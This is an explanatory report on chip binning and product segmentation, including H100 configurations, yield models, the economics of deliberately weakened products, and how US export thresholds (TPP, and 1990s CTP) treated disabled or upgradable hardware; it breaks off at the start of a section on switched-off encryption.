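# Disabled features on identical chips: why chipmakers sell them, and what they mean for export thresholds and for counting compute

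## How one die becomes several products

Chipmakers often sell one chip design as several products. All of them contain the same circuits, but in the cheaper ones the maker has switched some circuits off or capped their speed. The practice is decades old in ordinary computer processors and graphics cards. It became a matter for governments when they began to restrict exports of computers and chips by performance, because they had to decide whether a limit should apply to what the silicon could do with everything running or to what the product does as sold.

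### From wafer to product

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory builds up circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto one small rectangle after another, until a grid of identical rectangles covers the wafer. Each rectangle is a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Machines test the dies while they are still on the wafer by pressing fine needles against their contact points and running trial calculations. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts each good die on a small base, the package, which connects it to power and to the rest of the computer. AI chips usually have stacks of fast memory in the same package. The packaged chips then go through another round of tests.

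The projecting machine can cover a rectangle of at most about 858 square millimetres at once, according to a magazine article carried by Readly (2024), and the dies for AI chips are just under that limit. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, announced the H100 chip in 2022. Its die, GH100, measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022). The die before it measured 826 square millimetres. NVIDIA had no room to make the die larger for the generation after GH100, so it joined two dies together.

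Specks of dust and small errors in the layers ruin circuits at random spots on the wafer, and a larger die contains more of these flaws on average. Suppose (the figure is invented) that there is one flaw per ten square centimetres. A die the size of GH100 covers 8.14 square centimetres, so it would have 0.81 flaws on average, and the chance of it having none would be e^−0.81, or about 44 percent. If a single flaw made a die worthless, the factory would throw away more than half of the roughly sixty dies of this size that fit on a wafer.

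Designers get around this problem by building most of a large processor from copies of one block. The maker can test each copy and switch it off without affecting the others. In an ordinary computer's processor, the block is a core, a unit that can run a program by itself. The nearest equivalent in NVIDIA's chips is the streaming multiprocessor, which this report calls a core block. (NVIDIA also uses "core" for a single arithmetic unit. Each core block has 128 of the most common type, so NVIDIA's advertising counts cores in the thousands.) The full GH100 design has 144 core blocks, arranged in 72 pairs, and the flagship H100 module, the SXM5, has 132. A die can therefore lose six pairs and still qualify for the SXM5. At the invented flaw rate, well over 99 percent of dies would qualify even if every flaw disabled a whole pair, as long as the flaws were inside the core blocks. A flaw in a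 circuit that exists only once can still make the whole die unusable.

NVIDIA sells the same die in a second form, a card that plugs into the standard PCIe slot of a server, with 114 core blocks. Its architecture paper, where NVIDIA sets out all three configurations, confirms the counts:

| | Full GH100 design | H100 SXM5 module | H100 PCIe card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core blocks | 144 | 132 | 114 |
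| Share of core blocks in use | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| Tensor cores (units for matrix arithmetic) | 576 | 528 | 456 |
| Memory stacks | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared cache on the die | 60 MB | 50 MB | 50 MB |

Chipmakers test every finished die and sort the dies into products, a process called binning. They note which blocks fail and what clock speed the rest can hold at an acceptable power draw, then assign each die to the best product it qualifies for. Spheron, a cloud GPU company, writes in *NVIDIA H100 Specs* that H100 dies that cannot run 132 blocks reliably can still ship as PCIe cards with 114. That is plausible, but Spheron is an outsider, and only NVIDIA knows how many of the 114-block cards carry dies that could have run 132. Makers also switch off working parts so they can sell one die at several prices, which is called product segmentation.

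The chipmaker promises the buyer a certain number of working blocks but doesn't specify which ones. GH100 groups its core blocks into eight clusters of eighteen, and the PCIe card has "7 or 8" clusters in use, so two cards with the same name can have different parts of the die running. The SXM5 module has 66 working pairs of blocks, which do not divide evenly among eight clusters. The researcher Glenn Lockwood marks this with a question mark in his notes on the chip.

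A chip's enabled performance is what it can do as sold, with its limits in force. Its disabled capacity is the working circuits on the die that are switched off. Even NVIDIA's top H100 has twelve core blocks switched off, along with one-sixth of its cache and the controllers for a sixth memory stack. The amount of disabled capacity varies from die to die because some of the switched-off blocks are broken. At the invented flaw rate, the average die has less than one flaw, so nearly all twelve blocks would work. Only NVIDIA knows the true rate and how many blocks it rejects for being slow or power-hungry.

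### Where a limit can sit

Four kinds of limit are common, and they differ in who can lift them and when. The most lasting is a circuit left out of the design. If a designer omits 64-bit arithmetic from a die, or includes 144 core blocks instead of 160, the limit is fixed once the factory makes the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. After that, even the maker would need a new design and new masks to add the missing circuits.

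The next method in order of permanence is the fuse, a one-time programmable element on the die that the maker can use to switch a feature off permanently. It is a tiny piece of conductor or insulator that a burst of current alters irreversibly. At the factory, test equipment burns a pattern of fuses that records which blocks to leave off. Each time the chip powers up, its control circuits read the pattern and give those blocks no work, and often no power. The maker makes this choice once, between testing and shipment. A buyer cannot restore a burned fuse without laboratory work on the bare silicon, and ordinarily the maker cannot either.

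However, a fuse only stores a value. If fixed circuits read the value and act on it, the limit is as permanent as the fuse. If software reads it and enables features accordingly, anyone who can replace the software can bypass the limit.

Limits in signed firmware are easier to change. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts, and it can contain maximum clock speeds, power caps and lists of permitted features. The maker signs the firmware with a secret key. The chip has the matching public key in its permanent circuits and will not load firmware that fails the signature check. The maker can therefore tighten or loosen the limits after the sale by issuing a new signed version, if the owner installs it. Anyone else who wants to change them needs a flaw in the signature check or a stolen key.

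A limit is easiest to remove when it is set in the driver (the program through which the operating system uses the chip) or on the circuit board, for example by a resistor or a value in rewritable memory. Whoever controls the computer can change these with a modified driver or a soldering iron. The maker can release a new driver to block such changes, but the owner can keep the old one. Some limits of this sort exist for the owner's convenience. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, for example, lets an administrator divide one H100 into as many as seven instances, each with its own share of the chip, and undo the division later.

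A limit held in firmware, a driver or rewritable memory is a changeable setting, also called a "mutable bit". In principle it can be altered after sale, in some cases only by the maker and in others by anyone with physical access and basic tools. Most products combine fuses with changeable settings. Makers usually turn off core blocks with fuses and cap clocks with firmware, though NVIDIA's lists of H100 configurations give the block counts without naming the mechanism.

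### What a maker can limit

The most obvious way to make a lesser product from a die is to disable some of its cores, and the next is to run the cores more slowly. The two H100 products differ in both. The PCIe card has 86 percent of the SXM5 module's core blocks but, in NVIDIA's preliminary figures, 80 percent of its peak speed, which implies that its blocks also run at a clock about 7 percent slower. That estimate is rough because the figures are rounded. Slower clocks save power, and the card draws at most 350 watts, compared with the 700 Lockwood lists for the module.

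A chipmaker can also limit particular number formats. Formats with more bits store numbers more precisely. Weather models and physics simulations often need 64 bits, but neural networks can use 16 or 8. Each halving of the length lets the same hardware do roughly twice as many operations and move twice as many numbers per second. Slowing down only a chip's 64-bit arithmetic makes it a poor choice for physics simulations that need that precision, with almost no effect on AI development.

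A chip's memory size and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and die, can vary separately. Both H100 products have 80 gigabytes of memory in five stacks, but the module uses a newer, faster type. The links between chips matter most to buyers who train large AI models, because training is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. The module's links carry 900 gigabytes per second, while the PCIe card has an optional bridge that joins two chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

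These last differences do not appear in a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA reports that one PCIe card delivered 65 percent of the module's performance on a set of ten data-analytics, AI and scientific applications, although the card's peak speed is 80 percent of the module's.

### Peak performance and TPP

Peak performance can be calculated without running the chip, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units, the operations each completes per clock cycle, and the number of cycles per second. AMD's *Peak Theoretical Performance Metrics* (2023) lists 256 operations per cycle for each of the small processors in one of its chip families. With 32 of them running at 1.25 billion cycles per second, the peak is 10.24 trillion operations per second, the figure AMD prints for the smallest configuration. Real software runs slower because the units wait for data.

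AI chips mostly perform multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add a third. Each one counts as two operations by convention, according to WikiChip. Datasheets state peak speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), or in TFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part.

US export rules use a unit built on the same arithmetic, total processing performance or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers the controls. The formula is

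TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates in trillions per second and the bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. The 2 follows the datasheet convention, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the advertised speed. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up. The unit is still in force: a BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to data centers sets its threshold at 12 million TPP summed over many chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

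Suppose a hypothetical chip has 50,000 units, each of which completes one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, at one billion cycles per second. It performs 50 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which its datasheet will advertise as 100 trillion operations per second, or 100 TFLOPS. Its TPP is 2 × 50 × 16 = 1,600. If the maker burns fuses that switch off a fifth of the units, the TPP falls to 1,280. If the maker instead keeps all the units and uses a driver to cap the clock at 0.8 billion cycles per second, the TPP is also 1,280, even though nobody can undo the fuses and the owner could remove the driver cap in an afternoon.

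Multiplying by the bit length corrects for short formats. If the invented chip can split each unit to handle two pairs of 8-bit numbers, its advertised speed doubles to 200 trillion operations per second without any new silicon worth mentioning. The TPP stays at 200 × 8 = 1,600. Not every chip trades speed for length so evenly, and where formats give different TPPs BIS takes the highest. The H100 SXM5 shows how far they can differ, on NVIDIA's preliminary figures:

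| Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, on tensor cores | 60 | 3,840 |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 60 | 1,920 |
| 16-bit, on tensor cores | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 8-bit, on tensor cores | 2,000 | 16,000 |

The H100's TPP on these figures is 16,000, and NVIDIA could remove its 64-bit arithmetic altogether without lowering it.

Advertised speeds need a second correction, for sparsity. Many of the numbers in a trained neural network are close to zero, and a developer can set some of them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. When two of every four numbers are zero, the H100 can skip those multiplications, and NVIDIA then quotes double the speed, 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The doubled figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, and a network without the right pattern of zeros runs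 no faster. NVIDIA's claim of "one exaFLOP" (a million trillion operations per second) for a system of 256 H100s uses the doubled figure. Without sparsity, the same system peaks at about a quarter of that speed with 16-bit numbers, and at about 1.5 percent of it with the 64-bit numbers traditionally used in supercomputer rankings. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity.

BIS defines the rate in the formula as the theoretical maximum, which it assumes is "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its published material. Manufacturers publish figures for products with their limits in force, so the formula measures enabled performance. A GH100 die with all 144 core blocks running at the SXM5 module's clock speed would have a TPP of roughly 17,500. The same die has a TPP of 16,000 when NVIDIA sells it as an SXM5 module and 12,800 when NVIDIA sells it as a PCIe card.

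## Before 2000: why makers sell weakened versions of one product

Chipmakers disable parts of a die so they can sell flawed dies and offer a cheaper version to buyers who won't pay for the full chip. Both motives often apply to the same product, and their relative importance changes as the factory gets better at making it.

### Saving flawed dies

The simplest model of yield, the share of dies a factory can sell, uses the Poisson distribution. If flaws land at random and independently of one another, the chance that a die has exactly k of them is

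P(k) = e^−m × m^k ÷ k!

where m is the average number per die, or the density of flaws multiplied by the die's area. For NVIDIA's GH100 die at the invented density of 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, m is 0.814 and the chance of no flaw is again 44 percent. The chance of exactly one is 0.814 times that, or 36 percent. A maker that can sell a die with one block switched off can therefore sell 80 percent of its dies instead of 44 percent. On a wafer of sixty dies, that means 48 instead of 27. If the wafer costs $15,000 (also an invented figure), the silicon in each saleable die costs about $310 instead of $560.

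This assumes the flaw falls in a block the maker can spare. If those blocks cover only 70 percent of the die, the maker can save only 70 percent of the dies with one flaw, and the saleable share drops from 80 percent to about 70 percent.

The model also assumes that flaws ignore one another, and in practice they cluster. A bad patch on the wafer puts several flaws on one die and leaves others clean, so more dies escape altogether than the Poisson formula predicts. According to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, the simple formula is badly pessimistic for large chips. Engineers often use the negative binomial model instead, which appears in *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) as

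Yield = (1 + DS ÷ c)^−c

where D is the density of flaws, S is the die's area and c describes the clustering (the smaller c is, the more the flaws bunch together). The same model is part of *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), a method for planning an AI chip and its manufacture together. With c set at 3 for illustration, 49 percent of the dies have no flaw and 31 percent have one. The total is still 80 percent, but salvage now raises output by about two-thirds instead of nearly doubling it.

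A maker can use salvaged dies in two ways. It can set the specification of its best product a little below the full design, as NVIDIA did with the H100 SXM5, and switch off working blocks in the perfect dies to match. Or it can sell the perfect dies as one product and the flawed ones as a cheaper one.

When a maker sells two products, flaws in manufacturing determine how many of each the factory produces. At the invented density the maker gets 36 cheaper chips for every 44 full ones, whatever mix buyers want, and the mix shifts as the factory improves. Suppose the density falls to 0.02 flaws per square centimetre and buyers want the two products in equal numbers. A wafer now holds about 51 perfect dies and 8 with a single flaw. Half of those 59 dies have to become the cheaper chip, so the maker must switch off a working block in about 21 perfect ones. Most of the cheaper chips, which were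 introduced as a way to sell flawed dies, are then made from perfect dies.

### Charging different buyers different prices

The maker could sell those 21 dies as full chips if it cut the price far enough. But every buyer would then get the lower price, including those who would have paid the old one. The maker would like to charge each buyer what the chip is worth to them, but it usually doesn't know how much that is, and when it does, the buyers who pay less may resell to those who would pay more.

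The economist McAfee (2001) gives the example of methyl methacrylate, a plastics ingredient that DuPont and Rohm & Haas sold for both industrial use and dentures. They sold it to industry as a powder for 85 cents a pound, and to licensed dental laboratories as a liquid for $22 a pound. Bootleggers bought the powder, extracted the dental material and sold it to dentists. Rohm & Haas considered adulterating the powder to make it unfit for dentures, and one licensee suggested adding a trace of arsenic or lead. Instead, the company apparently just spread a rumour that it had adulterated the powder.

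A weakened chip is good enough for buyers who pay little but not for those who would pay a lot. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, argued that manufacturers intentionally damage part of their output to charge different prices, and that the practice can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses.

Suppose a chipmaker faces 100 engineering firms and 100 households, each of which wants one chip, and chips cost nothing to make. A firm would pay up to 1,000 for the full chip and 500 for a weakened one. A household would pay up to 400 for the full chip and 350 for the weakened one. If the maker sells only the full chip, its best price is 1,000. Only the firms buy, and the maker earns 100,000. A price of 400 would bring in the households but earn only 80,000.

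Now the maker adds the weakened chip at 350. It can no longer charge the firms 1,000 for the full chip, because a firm would gain 150 by buying the weakened one instead. To match that gain, the full chip can be priced at no more than 850. The maker then earns 85,000 from the firms and 35,000 from the households, or 120,000 in total. Each firm pays 150 less than before. Each household pays exactly what the chip is worth to it, so it is no worse off, and at 349 it would be slightly better off.

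The result depends on the households having had no chip before the weakened version was sold. If there are 200 households instead of 100, and nothing else changes, the maker's best single price is 400, and everyone buys a full chip at that price. Adding the weakened version then raises the price firms pay from 400 to 850.

| | 100 firms, 100 households | 100 firms, 200 households |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | 1,000 | 400 |
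| Maker's earnings at that price | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Maker's earnings with two versions | 120,000 | 155,000 |
| Effect of the second version on each firm | gains 150 | loses 450 |
| Value of all chips to their users, one version | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Value of all chips to their users, two versions | 135,000 | 170,000 |

In the second case, the firms together lose 45,000 and the maker gains 35,000. The 10,000 difference is the value the maker destroyed by weakening 200 chips. The households still break even in money, but they have worse chips.

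Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, draws the same dividing line in a model with two kinds of buyer. Selling versions always raises total welfare if the buyers willing to pay less would otherwise get nothing. If a single price would have served everyone, total welfare can rise or fall. He also reports Deneckere and McAfee's finding that a Pareto improvement requires much stricter conditions when there are many kinds of buyer. Real chip markets have many kinds, so the outcome in the left-hand column of the table is possible, but there is no reason to think it is usual.

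A weakened version doesn't always pay the maker, either. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out exactly when it does. His model has a seller with market power and two versions that cost the same amount, c, to make. A buyer who values the full version at v values the weakened one at λ(v), which rises with v but not as fast. Selling both versions is profitable if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) ÷ (v − c)

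falls as v rises, measured around the price the seller would charge if it sold only the full version. In other words, the damage has to take proportionally more from the keen buyers than from the others. In the example, where c is zero, a household keeps 88 percent of the chip's value and a firm keeps 50 percent. If both kept 50 percent, the weakened chip would be worth 200 to a household, the two prices could be at most 700 and 200, and the maker would earn 90,000. It would do better to sell to the firms alone. McAfee proves the general point: damage that takes the same proportion from every buyer never pays.

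His model allows a continuous range of buyers, but production cost matters more when there are only two kinds. If each chip in the first example cost 200 to make, the maker would earn 80,000 whether it sold one version or two, and at any higher cost it would drop the weakened one. Selling a weakened version therefore suits products that are cheap to make compared with their price.

Damaging a chip is most profitable when it removes something that the high-paying buyers need and the others would hardly miss. If the firms had valued the weakened chip at only 350, the same as the households, the maker could have kept the full chip at 1,000 and earned 135,000. The maker also needs to have no close rivals because, as McAfee points out, a competitive market would offer only the better version when both cost the same to make.

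Varian also gives a psychological reason to add versions. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people chose between an Emerson microwave oven at $109.99 and a Panasonic at $179.99, and 43 percent took the Panasonic. When the choice also included a better Panasonic at $199.99, 60 percent took the $179.99 model, apparently because it had become the compromise. So a maker may want to offer a top version even if few people buy it.

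### Slow trains, slow parcels and a slow printer

Companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their products long before economists had a theory of the practice. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railways that ran third-class carriages with wooden benches and no roof. A roof would have cost little, but in Dupuit's view the companies left it off so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third.

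Varian also takes a modern case from Deneckere and McAfee's paper. Federal Express offered next-day delivery at two prices, promising arrival before 10 a.m. at the higher one, and would typically make two trips to an address instead of delivering the cheaper parcels early. McAfee later tested the company's two-day service. In March 2006 he sent one next-day and one two-day parcel from Pasadena to each of four destinations at the same time. Tracking records showed that three of the two-day parcels sat in Los Angeles for a day and then took one day to travel. He called the results mixed, and four pairs of parcels are a small sample.

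The closest case to chips is a printer, also from Deneckere and McAfee's paper. In May 1990 IBM launched the LaserPrinter E, which was almost identical to its existing LaserPrinter but printed five pages a minute instead of ten. According to McAfee, it sold for about 60 percent of the original's price, in line with a new Hewlett-Packard printer that was becoming popular with households. McAfee quotes a 1990 review by Jones, based on tests of several machines, which found that the E's controller differed only in having five more chips, four of them firmware. IBM had paid for these extra chips to slow the printer by inserting wait states, pauses in which the electronics do nothing.

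A launch report in Tech Monitor complicates this by describing the $1,500 E as having a five-page-per-minute engine from the Japanese company Okidata, which would mean that the mechanism itself was slow. But the report also says that the E could be converted to the ten-page-per-minute model, and a slow engine would make that conversion expensive. The review is better evidence of what limited the speed, because it is based on what its testers found in the machines. Either way, IBM sold the E with a way to upgrade it to the faster model.

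Sony did much the same with the minidisc, a small recordable disc that it sold in 60-minute and 74-minute versions. As McAfee describes it, the shorter disc carried a code that made the recorder leave part of the disc unused. Sony put the code in an area that resellers could not rewrite. When McAfee was writing, the 60-minute disc cost about $3.00 and the 74-minute disc about $4.50.

### The 486SX

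Intel's 486 processor, which shipped in volume from late 1989, had on its die a floating-point unit, a set of circuits for fast arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. In earlier PCs this unit was a separate chip that cost several hundred dollars. Most owners didn't buy one, so most software didn't use it. The main exceptions were spreadsheets and computer-aided design. The unit therefore came very close to McAfee's ideal of a feature that only the high payers need.

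In mid-1991 Intel released the 486SX, a 486 with the floating-point unit disabled. Tredennick (1991), writing in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, counted three products made from essentially the same die: the full 486DX at $588, the 486SX at $258, and the 487SX, an upgrade for SX owners, at $799. The 487SX was a complete 486 that went into a second socket on the circuit board and signalled the original processor to shut off. Someone who bought an SX and later the upgrade paid $1,057 and had two 486 dies in the machine, one of them idle. Tredennick asked whether Intel had finally gone too far, but the SX sold very well.

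Sources disagree on whether the SX was a salvage product, as many people believed. Florida State University's *Intel 486SX Microprocessor* says that the first ones were DX chips that had failed tests of the floating-point unit or the cache. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, on the computer-history site OS/2 Museum, disputes this for two reasons. Yields are usually worst in a chip's first months, yet Intel sold the 486 for about eighteen months before it released the SX. The chips also report different identification numbers when they start up, model 0 for the early DX and model 2 for the SX. The site found no sign that Intel could change the number after manufacture, and if it couldn't, each die was already an SX or a DX before testing.

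A man who introduced himself as Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the SX later confirmed this account in the comments. He wrote that the original SX differed from the DX only in its identification number and in a bond wire (a fine wire connecting the die to its package) that disabled the floating-point unit. He said that Intel never tested the disabled unit, that yields were excellent, and that the purpose was to compete with AMD's cheap 386 processors without lowering the price of the flagship. He also objected to the salvage story because most flaws stop the whole processor from working, and Intel couldn't have been sure that a die with an unknown flaw in one corner would stay reliable. He is one person recalling events decades later, but the identification numbers and launch dates fit what he says.

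The yield formula supports him as well. Suppose the die covers 1.6 square centimetres and the floating-point unit takes up 0.3 of them (both figures are invented). At a very high density of one flaw per square centimetre, 1,000 dies would include about 202 perfect ones and 71 with flaws only in the floating-point unit, or roughly one SX for every three DXs. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, the numbers are 852 and 26, or one SX for every 33 DXs. Intel could not have supplied a mass-market chip from these partly flawed dies unless its factories had high flaw rates.

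### Why makers start from one design

Because SX buyers had no use for the floating-point unit, Intel could save silicon by leaving it out, and eventually it did. The engineer dates the change to the SX's third version, but another commenter on OS/2 Museum opened two chips from the older manufacturing process and found no floating-point unit in either, so Intel may have made the change sooner.

Makers have reason to wait before designing a smaller die, because a second design has large costs that don't depend on how many chips they sell. Engineers have to lay out and check the smaller die, the factory needs a separate set of masks, and the test programs need rewriting. Suppose all that costs $30 million and the smaller die saves $20 per chip. The second design pays for itself only after 1.5 million chips. Below that number, it is cheaper to give every buyer the full die and switch part of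 it off. McAfee gives the same explanation for a DVD player by Sharp. The cheaper model could play European discs, but a plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button. This let Sharp sell two models with the economies of scale of building one.

Using one design also saves on inventory. A wafer takes months to pass through a factory, and a maker with two dies has to guess the split between them before production starts. A wrong guess leaves it with unsold stock of one and a shortage of the other. With a single die, it can decide the split after testing, when it has orders. Varian recommended the same approach to sellers of software and other information goods. He advised them to design the product for the top of the market first, make its features easy to remove, and take features away to create the other versions.

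### How many of the disabled parts work

An outsider can usually find out how much of a die is disabled by comparing the product's specification with the full design or by opening the package and looking. It is harder to find out how much of the disabled part would work. Even Intel didn't know for the 486SX, because it never tested the units. The yield formula gives an estimate. If flaws are independent, the disabled part works with probability e^−(flaw density × its area), regardless of whether the rest of the die passed its tests. For the hypothetical floating-point unit of 0.3 square centimetres, that is 97 percent at 0.1 flaws per square centimetre and 74 percent at one flaw per square centimetre. If flaws cluster, the odds are somewhat better, because a die that is clean elsewhere probably missed the bad patches.

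That estimate works only if the maker chooses which blocks to disable without testing them. When the maker tests first and turns off the worst blocks, the disabled ones are more likely than average to be broken, slow or power-hungry.

Sales figures can help show whether a maker disabled working parts on purpose. If it sells far more of the weakened chip than flaws could account for, most of those chips must contain good parts that it turned off. One reader of OS/2 Museum expects this to be Intel's normal practice today, with the company selling partly defective dies as lesser models and disabling good ones when there are not enough to fill the orders, but he offers no figures. Low sales would not show that the disabled parts were defective, since a maker may also weaken good dies for a product that few people buy.

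The owner of a cheap model has to switch a disabled block back on to find out whether it works, and many owners of processors and graphics cards took that risk after 2000.

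## The 1990s: export rules meet upgradable computers and dormant encryption

By then US export officials had spent a decade dealing with products that could become more powerful after the sale. Buyers could expand some computers by plugging in more processors. Some encryption devices left the factory with every function switched off, to be turned on later with a code or a card.

### Composite theoretical performance

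From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on sales to the Eastern Bloc through a committee, CoCom. In 1984 the United States made a separate agreement with Japan on the fastest computers. The two governments controlled about ten machines by name, and the US Commerce Department told manufacturers informally which new models it would add. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study the department funded, reports that manufacturers came to see these decisions as arbitrary.

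In June 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP). Like TPP, it was a theoretical figure that depended only on the hardware. The formula combined the speed of each type of arithmetic circuit with the length of the numbers it worked on, and gave a little weight to how fast data moved inside the machine. The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

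The United States and Japan agreed in 1991 to treat any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. Depending on the country, a buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance or audits of the programs the machine ran. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because her company's workstations had passed it. In February 1994 the Commerce Department raised it to 1,500 MTOPS.

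In January 1996 the department's Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) replaced the single threshold with different rules for four tiers of countries. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the system in *Export Controls* (1998). For Tier 3, which included China, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. Tier 4 countries could buy almost nothing.

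The bureau raised the 2,000 figure to 6,500 (Federal Register, 1999). A year later the government merged the military and civilian thresholds at 28,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 2000), more than 140 times the 1991 figure. It raised the threshold again in January 2001.

### Computers with empty slots

Faster processors explain much of this increase, but officials were also losing track of how many processors a machine had. In the early 1990s, workstation makers began selling computers in which several processors shared one memory and one operating system. The Silicon Graphics Challenge could hold 36 processors and the Cray CS6400 could hold 64. Most programs could use added processors without changes. To add them, the owner usually only had to turn the machine off, insert a board and restart it. On the CS6400, the owner could insert a board while the machine was running.

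Many buyers started with a few processors and left the other slots empty. According to Goodman and colleagues, a small version cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and a full one could cost over a million. Anyone with the small version and enough money could turn it into the full one.

Export officials rated a computer by its configuration when it left the country. Suppose, as a simplification, that each processor rates 400 MTOPS and that the ratings add up. A computer with four processors then rates 1,600 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules an exporter could sell it to a military buyer in China without a licence. If the computer has 36 processor slots, the buyer can later fill them and raise the rating to 14,400 MTOPS, twice the level at which even a civilian buyer would have needed a licence.

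The Commerce Department knew that this could happen. William Reinsch, its under secretary for export administration, told a Senate subcommittee in September 1998 that a buyer could get several systems rated well below 2,000 or even 1,000 MTOPS and upgrade them to 5,000 or 6,000 or more. He called this "attainable performance or scalability" in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998).

To tighten the system, Congress had required exporters to notify the department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. In November 1998 a Defense Department study described a way around this rule. An exporter could give notice of a machine below 7,000 MTOPS, and the buyer could then add processors rated below 2,000 each without anyone having to report them. Inspections offered little protection. By the middle of that month, US officials had completed one check in China under an agreement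 reached in June. The people who did such checks had no specific computer training and could do little more than confirm where a machine was.

### Rating a machine by what it could become

Goodman and colleagues asked which computers the government had no practical way of controlling. They listed six traits that make a computer hard to track: small size, age, easy expansion, large numbers in use, sales through dealers, and a low price for the smallest version. Makers normally learned about changes to their machines from the engineers who serviced them, so if owners could install processors themselves, the maker might never find out.

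They therefore rated every Challenge and CS6400 at its largest configuration, even those sold with most of their slots empty. This rating is the machine's attainable performance, the most a buyer could get out of the hardware without the maker's help. In mid-1995, the most powerful machines they judged uncontrollable had an attainable performance of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Any threshold below that would restrict honest exporters without stopping a determined buyer.

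Goodman and colleagues also forecast that the figure would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. They estimated that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped, once many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. The machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were therefore already coming onto the market in 1995.

A threshold also had an upper limit, because it served no purpose above the level that military work required. The study drew on interviews with people who used computers for weapons design, code-breaking and military operations, and found a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations at about 10,000. A useful threshold lay between the performance buyers could already get and the performance these uses needed. The government chose 7,000 for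 civilian buyers in Tier 3, which was at the top of that range for 1995.

The study mostly set aside another way to upgrade, which was to link ordinary workstations over an office network. No government could control the parts, but the network carried data at a tenth to a hundredth the speed of the connections inside a more tightly built machine. Linked workstations did well on jobs that split into independent pieces and poorly on others, including weather prediction. The study argued that a threshold based on them would be too lenient toward machines that had the same rating but could do far more.

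The Georgia Institute of Technology's page for *Building on the Basics* (1995) credits the study with much of the basis for the changes that Clinton announced in October 1995. GAO objected that the study had no empirical evidence or analysis for its conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable. The objection has some force. The study had to be done in about three months, and it admits that controllability is partly a matter of judgement. It also reports that Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident they still knew where nearly all their machines were. The makers couldn't know how many processors each machine had, but that supports rating the machines at their largest configuration more than it supports giving up on tracking them.

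The 1995 study used attainable performance to decide how high the threshold should be. A regulator can also use it to rate each machine proposed for export. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) suggested in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that this second use, then a proposed change in licensing, would end the worry about upgrades made without the government's knowledge. They concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable but much weaker than before.

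Later Commerce Department guidance for licence applications used a method somewhere between the two ratings. If an exporter applied to sell an upgrade, it had to add the new processors to the buyer's existing machine and state the total, and officials judged the finished system. The imaginary computer from earlier would get a different rating under each method:

| What officials count | Processors | MTOPS | Above 2,000 (military buyers, 1996)? | Above 7,000 (civilian buyers, 1996)? |
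|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine as exported | 4 | 1,600 | No | No |
| The machine after an upgrade of 8 processors | 12 | 4,800 | Yes | No |
| The largest machine the buyer could build | 36 | 14,400 | Yes | Yes |

Rating a computer by its largest possible configuration closes the gap the Defense Department found, but it subjects a buyer who will never add a processor to the same controls as one who fills every slot. About half the computers made in the United States were exported, so this could cost manufacturers a lot. Rating the system as assembled avoids this problem, but it relies on exporters to file an application for the upgrade.

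The government mainly dealt with the problem by raising the thresholds. Until 2000 it kept separate Tier 3 thresholds for military and civilian buyers, partly because it thought a computer with eight processors was harder to obtain or assemble than one with four. It abandoned that distinction in the rule of October 2000 because the necessary processors, boards and operating systems were by then available worldwide.

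It replaced CTP itself in April 2006 with a formula called adjusted peak performance. Officials had considered alternatives, including a simple count of processors and formulas that included the speed of memory or of the links between processors. They explained in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that all of these were hard to define or needed more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

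### Encryption that shipped switched off

The buyer of an expandable computer had to find the extra processors, whereas the encryption devices that Hewlett-Packard (HP) proposed in 1996 already contained everything, so the buyer needed only permission to use it.

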